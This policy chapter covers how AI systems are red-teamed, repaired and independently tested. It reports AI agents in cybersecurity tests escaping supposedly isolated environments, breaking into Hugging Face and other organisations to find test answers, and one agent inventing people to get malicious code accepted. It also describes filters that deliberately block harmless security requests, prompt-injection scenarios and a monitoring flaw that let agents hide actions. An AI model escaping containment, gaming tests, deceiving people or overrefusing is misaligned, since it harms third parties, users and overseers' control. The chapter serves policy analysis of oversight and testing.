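The best measurement of what supervision does comes from a different exercise, the ECB's 2024 test of how well banks could recover from a serious cyberattack. The ECB had announced the test in March 2023. All 109 banks answered a 395-item questionnaire, and 28 of them faced closer checks, including a live attempt to restore their systems.

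Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, used confidential ECB data to see what changed. They first identified "laggards", banks that had spent less on security than their size, risks and other characteristics would predict. They then compared the change in spending at these banks with the change at the others, so that a general rise in security budgets would not count as an effect of the test. Their model gave a coefficient of 0.596, which converts to a percentage like this:

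e^0.596 − 1 ≈ 81%

Laggards raised their spending by about 81% relative to the other banks. The increase was clear among laggards that received serious findings or many questions about their data. It was smaller among those that got little attention from supervisors, and could have been due to chance.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on spending. After adjusting for differences between banks, the researchers found that significant attacks on laggards fell by about half relative to the others. In the unadjusted averages, successful attacks fell by 24% at laggards and 3% at other banks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Losses from attacks fell further at the other banks, though that difference was also uncertain. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that banks' incentives to report incidents may also have changed.

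The exercise had no pass mark, no automatic penalty and no published results for individual banks, although a bad result could influence a bank's capital requirements later. So a regulator may not need fines to get companies to invest in security. It does seem to need enough staff to read the results and question companies closely about them, and a law that only required thousands of AI deployers to submit test reports would not provide those staff.

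### Payment cards and medical devices

The payment-card standard is stricter about repairs. Card companies impose it by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data, though a small shop that leaves all of this to a payment firm is exempt from most of the testing. Other businesses must have a penetration test every year and after any significant change, as well as vulnerability scans every three months. They must fix exploitable weaknesses according to the risk, then repeat the test to confirm that the fixes worked.

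Many businesses pass an assessment and then fall out of compliance. Verizon, which assesses compliance with the standard, reported that about 55% of the organisations it checked in 2016 were still fully compliant between yearly assessments. The figure fell to 28% in 2019 and rose to 43% in 2020. Verizon has also said that none of the breached businesses its investigators examined over several years was fully compliant when the breach happened. This is only limited evidence for the standard, because most businesses were failing some part of it anyway and investigators look harder after a breach.

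Companies that passed could still be breached. Assessors certified the American retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, and within about three months attackers had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. There seems to be no controlled estimate of how many breaches the required tests prevent.

Since March 2023, US law has required a company that wants to sell a new medical device with software and a possible internet connection to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and repairing vulnerabilities after the sale. The FDA's guidance asks for penetration test results in the application and recommends further tests at regular intervals, such as every year. The manufacturer must repair known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

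This grading by severity is useful, but nobody seems to have measured whether the law has made devices harder to attack. Any effect will be slow to appear, because the law covers new applications and hospitals keep equipment for many years.

### How long AI repairs hold

An AI developer has four main kinds of repair, and they differ in how long they are likely to last.

Retraining changes the model's own behaviour. It can greatly reduce successful attacks, as it did for the models that now take experts hours to break, but it often protects best against the attacks used in training. The next version may also lose some of the improvement. In Franco's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 resisted attacks less well than Fable 5, so developers should keep every old attack and try it again on each new version.

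A filter is quicker, because the developer can block suspicious inputs or outputs without changing the model. In early 2025 Anthropic published results for filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within a week, four people had got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

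The filters still made attacks much harder, since most of the more than 300 participants failed. But a repair like this needs maintenance, as OpenAI also found with GPT-5.6.

Reducing an agent's permissions should be the longest-lasting repair, because it doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. A €50 cap on the furniture shop's refunds fails only if someone raises it, finds a flaw in the payment program or gives the agent another way to pay.

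Withdrawal works at once, except for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but every honest user loses the model too.

Nobody seems to have tracked a large collection of repaired jailbreaks for a year to see how many started working again. Such a study would take little effort if developers kept their old attacks, and a legislature could use the results to decide how often to require a retest.

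### Repairs that turn honest users away

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will stop mostly honest people. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 e-mails a month, of which ten contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly stops 1% of the other e-mails would produce:

attacks stopped: 0.9 × 10 = 9

honest e-mails stopped: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

If making the filter strict enough to catch all ten attacks raised the error rate to 5%, about 500 customers a month would have to wait for a person to read their complaint. That might be reasonable to protect a bank account, but it's a lot of delay to prevent a few wrongful refunds.

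Anthropic accepted a drawback of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's filters deliberately block many computer security requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through a wide safety margin before it reaches anything dangerous. Winsome Marketing, a marketing company, says on its blog that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards at launch, a figure that includes justified blocks.

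Developers can later refine a filter that blocks harmless research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology filter's rules with expert advice, then retrained the filter to allow more of this research. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests.

A testing requirement that counted only successful attacks would reward developers for making their systems refuse too many acceptable requests. Testers should therefore report wrongful refusals alongside the attack success rate, before and after each repair. China discourages overblocking by limiting refusals of acceptable questions to 5%.

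### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government's reaction to a weakness in Fable 5 shows what can happen without rules for judging how serious a finding is or what should follow it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

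On Friday 12 June the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the company shut off both models for everyone late that evening.

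Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organisations. It withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged a larger number of harmless requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some routine coding and debugging would temporarily go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, while the company refined the filter. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

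It is unclear how dangerous the original weakness was. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, an attacker gained little from the jailbreak. But most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the weakness minor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means that something reaches people who are not supposed to have it.

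Supporters of compulsory repairs can point out that the pressure worked. Anthropic had a new filter in place in under three weeks, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a filter against one technique is probably easier to build than a repair to a product that searches a company's documents. Still, few companies would spend months on a repair while their best product was off the market.

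Export controls were a poor remedy, however, because they regulate who may have a product, and the weakness was in what the product would do. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to a weaker model for two weeks, which would have left Fable available for everything else. Mythos came back before Fable, although Mythos had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users one by one. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

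The conditions for lifting the controls were loose as well. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No published standard specified what a model needed for that approval.

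The episode may also affect who reports weaknesses. A researcher who finds a modest jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it to the government could shut down a product that millions of people use. That possibility might make a competitor more willing to report one.

### Grading a finding by severity

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

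On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. A government that accepted the scale might have asked for a repair without stopping access. But the developer has a reason to score its own jailbreaks low, so someone else should be able to challenge the result. The first criterion is also relative to what attackers already have. If every company releases a more dangerous model, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less, so its score falls while the overall danger rises.

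The scale also fits the furniture shop poorly. A planted instruction that gets a refund gives the attacker money, not a new ability. A rule for systems like the shop's agent could grade the consequences instead, as in this example with invented time limits:

| What testers achieve | First step | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms that a named person placed an order | Watch the logs for similar requests | Within 90 days |
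| The agent pays a forbidden refund | Send all refunds to staff within 24 hours | Within 30 days, followed by a retest |
| The agent sends out many customers' addresses | Switch off its access to orders at once | Before the shop restores access, with a retest by someone independent |

Limits like these would let the shop keep the agent running for most purposes during the repair. They would also give officials an option other than doing nothing or closing the whole service.

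### Deadlines for repairs

Some evidence suggests that deadlines speed up repairs. In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to fix critical vulnerabilities in their internet-facing systems within 30 days of a report. Officials later said that the average repair time had fallen from 149 days to 20. A fall that large is hard to explain without the order, although other things also changed in those years.

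A single deadline would suit AI less well, because a developer can tighten a filter in days but may need months to retrain and check a model. If the law required a complete repair in 30 days, developers would probably add a crude filter that blocks many honest users along with the reported attack.

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices, a manufacturer should respond to a vulnerability that poses an uncontrolled risk by telling customers and offering temporary protection within 30 days, and distributing a repair within 60. A manufacturer that does this, belongs to an information-sharing group and knows of no serious harm need not file a separate formal report with the FDA. A similar rule might have required Microsoft to restrict within 30 days which e-mails Copilot could read, even if the final repair took longer.

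A repair deadline also needs a retest, because otherwise a company can meet it with a repair that doesn't work. The payment-card standard requires a retest, while the EU's rules for banks leave the check to the firm. For an AI system, the retest should include the reported attack, new variations on it and legitimate requests. Blocking 99% of attempts with one technique is a good result, but a tester who tried nothing else would not know whether a small change in wording gets past the filter.

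Some weaknesses will remain after the deadline because nobody knows how to remove them. India lets the head of an organisation accept a weakness, and the British code makes developers pass on a warning. A law could combine the two by letting a company keep running the system if it limits what an attacker could gain and warns the people at risk.

### Who should know, and when

A report of an unrepaired weakness can help attackers as well as the authority, so most rules keep it confidential at first. Regulators see the results of CBEST and the DORA tests, while the public gets at most a summary of the sector's common faults. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes.

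European manufacturers have had a stricter duty under the Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and further details within 72 hours. They don't have to report a vulnerability that only their testers have exploited. This spares the authorities many minor reports, but a serious vulnerability can also go unreported.

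Makers have less reason to repair a flaw if it will never be made public. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes it whether or not a repair exists. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days to publish the details so that users can install the update. Google reported that makers took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it sent them in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Nearly all of them met the deadline, though Google had no comparison group.

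The same policy would be riskier for jailbreaks, because they often work on several companies' models, as the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 did. If a researcher told only Anthropic and published once Anthropic had fixed its model, users of the other models would still be exposed. The researcher would have to warn every affected developer first, and the slowest could delay publication unless the same deadline applied to all of them.

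## Who can do the tests, and under what conditions

Repair deadlines achieve little unless competent testers have looked for weaknesses and are free to report them. A law could leave the testing to the provider or assign it to an outside firm paid by the provider, an accredited body, or the state.

### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Skill | Independence | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | High at the largest AI companies, often absent elsewhere | Low | Full, for its own model | Lowest per test |
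| A paid outside firm | Varies widely | Limited, because it wants the next contract | Whatever the contract allows | Fees, paid by the client |
| An accredited body | At least a minimum that someone has checked | Better, if the authority can withdraw accreditation | Whatever the law or contract allows | Fees, plus the cost of supervising the testers |
| The state | High at a few institutes, but scarce | Independent of the company, not of politics | Mostly voluntary in the US, though a law could compel it | Taxpayers' money |

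The biggest AI companies employ excellent testers, but outsiders still find vulnerabilities they miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Finding this took people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents.

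The furniture shop has nobody like that. If the law let it test its own agent, whoever built the agent would probably do the testing. An outside firm would do better, partly because it could try attacks that had worked on other clients' systems.

Accreditation is meant to keep incompetent firms out, as with India's approved auditors or the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. An authority could examine applicants by giving them an agent with several hidden weaknesses and counting how many they find. It would have to change the exam often, since a firm that was good at last year's attacks may not be good at this year's.

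Government testers have no client to please, and they may know things about foreign attackers that they cannot share with a private firm. But they answer to political superiors. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. A law that relied on government testers should therefore specify what they must publish, so that officials cannot withhold results, good or bad.

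### Choosing and paying one's own tester

Suppose two firms bid for the furniture shop's yearly test. One has a reputation for finding a dozen weaknesses and asking for expensive changes, and the other usually finds two. A shop that mainly wants a certificate will hire the second firm, and the first will notice that its thoroughness lost it the job. A tester can produce a favorable report without lying, by spending most of the week on the parts of the system that are unlikely to fail.

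The best evidence on what conditions make testers reliable comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, with factories that had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, and later added a bonus for accuracy, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

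A testing duty could copy the payment rules fairly easily. The shop would pay its €30,000 into a fund, and the authority would choose a tester with experience of similar agents. Repeating the measurement is harder, because two honest teams that attack the same agent can get different results. So the authority would also have to examine the tester's records to see whether it had tried a reasonable range of attacks and adapted them to the shop's defences.

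Brundage and colleagues propose milder rules for auditors of the largest AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion. Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

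### How many testers it would take

Suppose a law covered 1,000 AI systems and required three testers to spend 20 working days on each of them every year. At 220 working days a year per person, the law would need:

1,000 × 3 × 20 ÷ 220 ≈ 273 full-time testers

This does not include retests, supervisors or anyone to read the reports.

The European Commission's AI Office has over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models, and that about 40 more posts should open in 2027. If all 71 did nothing but test, they could cover about 260 systems a year. But they have plenty of other work, since the office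 has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

UK AISI has more testers, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its staff could test roughly 370 systems if they gave up all their research. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, and estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its work or $84 million to be properly equipped. Assuming a tester costs $200,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 75 testers, who could test about 275 systems. Even if all three bodies did nothing but testing, they could not test 1,000 systems between them.

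GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions difficulties other than money: rigid promotion structures, and security clearance rules that can keep experts out of classified discussions if they have not lived in Britain for long.

The number of testers needed depends heavily on what the law covers. If the law applied only to 30 of the most advanced models, the same test would take about eight people, which any of these bodies could manage. If it covered 1,000 simple shop agents and one tester spent five days on each, the work would take 23 people. States can therefore test a few models thoroughly or many products briefly, but they would need private firms to test many products thoroughly.

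Those firms are scarce too, at least for the most advanced models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes qualified independent evaluators as even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff, and the EU's Code of Practice excuses a company that cannot find one. Testing ordinary agents takes less specialized expertise, and many firms that already do penetration tests could learn to do it. Automating the attacks would save time, though people would still have to design the tests and check the results. A legislature could also start with the 100 systems that could do the most damage, which would need only 27 testers, and add others as the profession grew.

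### What a tester needs from the company

A skilled tester can still produce a poor report if the company gives them the wrong version of a model, tells them nothing about it and wants an answer by Friday. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three levels:

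| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings and train it further | Substantial, such as how the filters work and how often they err | A large increase in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings and the filters | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

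The levels were designed for capability evaluations. A vulnerability test needs the version the public will use, with every filter switched on, but a version without safeguards also helps. If an attack fails on the public version, a tester who can switch off the filters can find out whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack, and then work on the weaker of the two.

Testers with more access could leak a list of working attacks or reveal one company's secrets to another client that competes with it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of this risk with temporary accounts, records of what each tester did, confidentiality agreements and, for the most sensitive material, work on the company's premises. Many auditors in other industries already work this way. Charnock and colleagues do not measure how many more vulnerabilities testers find at each level of access,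 which a legislature would want to know before requiring the most intrusive level.

Time may be the easiest of the three to improve. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, far short of the 20 business days in the EU's Code. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong. But longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the findings no longer apply to the version it sells.

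The furniture shop could not offer even AL2 for its rented model, so its testers would need some cooperation from the AI company. If the law gave testers rights only against the shop, they could not examine the model, which is the part most likely to follow a planted instruction.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

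METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can publicly object to cuts it finds excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The team does not see customer data or legally privileged correspondence. It also generally does not see the design of the models, which Anthropic worries could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors.

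UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent. So when "independent evaluators" are said to have examined a model, it matters which tier they were in.

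Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of them. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could choose to end its arrangement with METR.

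### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had tried something similar on a small scale that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. The researchers could see internal code and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and their devices never left the building.

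External evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs. Two people found these vulnerabilities in three weeks, which is good evidence that access matters. The public knows much less about the flaws than OpenAI does, because the company received a 61-page report, while the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it.

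On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

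OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. According to Apollo's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its team of six will stay for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's first visit lasts only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

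Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's programme falls well short of that, because assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

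The critics are right about the promise, since few employees need approval to talk to a colleague. But even the limited version gives outsiders more access than they usually get from a company with no legal duty to admit them. The choice of subject matters more for vulnerability testing, because most of this work examines whether OpenAI's models behave as the company intends, and little of it whether a stranger could trick a customer's agent into paying a refund.

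### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on employees who will tell them where to look. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

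The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, even though "talking to METR was my job". He suspects the real reason was his warnings that the industry was losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni thought OpenAI was implying he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said that employees who worked closely with outside safety groups would now fear for their jobs.

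Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect, or the researchers may be correct that the stated reason was a pretext. Whichever account is true, employees elsewhere in the company may become more careful about what they tell METR.

A testing duty could reduce this problem by stating what employees may tell an authorised tester and protecting them from dismissal for doing so. The company would still need a remedy against someone who passed its trade secrets to a competitor. The tester could keep a record of each conversation so that a court could check what the employee had disclosed.

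### Testers nobody invited

Outsiders also found EchoLeak and the Salesforce flaw, so the law should not deter them. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, ruling that a police officer had not violated it when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was improper. Breaking a chatbot's terms of service is therefore probably not a federal crime in itself, although the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of someone's access.

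Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon counts as finding a "security" flaw. The legal risk is greater when other people's property is involved. If a researcher e-mails a planted instruction to the furniture shop and receives a real refund or a real customer's address, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence.

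The more common danger is that a company closes the researcher's account. AI companies' terms often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and an automated system can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same thing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. To protect researchers' accounts, companies might let universities or other independent bodies vouch for them, and would let researchers appeal suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The proposal would not protect someone who used a jailbreak to do harm and called it research afterwards.

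The results have been modest. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities. In October 2024 the US government refused to exempt AI safety researchers from a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the obstacles these researchers described had other causes, such as terms of service. In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research. That same month Brundage and colleagues still recommended that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbors. They would limit the protection to people who follow established good practice, and word it so that victims of a careless test could still get compensation.

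A voluntary promise also covers only the company that makes it. Even if the AI company welcomes attacks on its model, the furniture shop can still object to attacks on its own agent. A law could fill that gap by protecting researchers who use their own accounts and money, stop as soon as they have shown that a weakness exists, and report it privately. It would not protect someone who downloaded a thousand customers' addresses as more dramatic proof.

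### Tests that reached the outside world

Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all found that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI ran its tests internally, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models found flaws in a shared service with an internet connection, used it to get online, and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's to look for answers to the test. Many of the tasks they discussed with each other were tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day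 before the models got into Hugging Face.

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access, while the instructions told the models that it didn't. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, though one model continued after identifying its target as real. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

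The British institute had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

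A provider, an outside firm and a state institute all made serious mistakes within a few months, so a law can't avoid the problem by choosing the right kind of tester. But these were capability evaluations, in which the models were told to break into something and ran with some or all of their usual safeguards off. A person who sends planted instructions to a copy of the furniture shop's agent creates far less danger. The danger grows when testers use one AI model to attack another, because the attacking model must also be allowed to attack. A testing duty would probably encourage this kind of automated testing, since it is the obvious answer to the shortage of testers.

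Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Several of these practices could become legal conditions for tests that use a capable attacking model:

- Run the test in an isolated environment without internet access, and verify this every time.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and repair any way out that it finds.
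- Check that the task has a solution, because models that get stuck tend to look for one elsewhere.
- Tell the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to work, while "you do not have internet access" may persuade the model that a real website is part of the test.
- Monitor the model's reasoning and actions during the test, and stop the run if it goes outside the agreed limits.

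Some tests need internet access to be realistic. AISI now requires its staff to justify that access each time instead of granting it by default, which would be a sensible rule for private testers too. The law would also have to specify who compensates victims when a test goes wrong. If the provider and the testing firm were both liable, each would have a reason to check the other's work, and neither could rely on the other to close the internet connection.

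If these precautions added two days to each 20-day test, testing the 1,000 systems would require 300 testers instead of 273. Precautions can also halt testing for a while, as when Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models that summer. A law requiring tests would have to specify whether a company could release a model during such a pause or had to wait until somebody could test it safely.

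## Whether a national authority can enforce the duty

A testing duty also needs an authority that can make companies comply, but many of the relevant companies are abroad. Suppose a bank in a mid-sized EU country uses an AI assistant that reads loan applications and recommends whether to lend. A local software firm built the assistant on a model it rents from an American company. One applicant hides an instruction in a scanned payslip, and the assistant recommends a loan the bank would normally refuse. The country's financial supervisor wants someone to find out how often this trick works and stop it.

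### Who can test and who can repair

Judging whether people can repay a loan is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's security requirements will cover new assistants of this kind from December 2027. Each of the three companies can do only part of the work.

| Company | What it can test | What it can repair | Who can give it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | The assistant in use, and whether staff catch its mistakes | What the assistant may decide without a person | The financial supervisor |
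| The local firm | The whole assistant, by sending it false documents | Instructions, filters and tools | A national authority, normally the same supervisor |
| The American company | The model, including its parameters | The model itself, by retraining it | The European Commission |

The supervisor can order the local firm to correct or withdraw the assistant, but it has no such power over the American company. The Commission has that power, but the duty to test the most capable models by attacking them concerns systemic risks, and a few bad loans at one bank are not systemic. The American company could therefore learn of the weakness and leave the model unchanged without breaking any rule.

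The supervisor may still get what it wants, because the local firm could add an ordinary program that compares the payslip with the salary arriving in the applicant's account. A hidden instruction alone would then no longer get anyone a loan. The firm could do this without the American company, but it would need that company's help to find out whether the next version of the model will have the same weakness.

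The AI Act requires a written agreement on such help. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that many firms rent a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its developer. Schnurr proposes that each company ask its own supplier, so the local firm would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer. This is practical, but the Act barely covers the cloud company's request to the developer. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Microsoft, which supported the paper's series, is one of the suppliers that would benefit.

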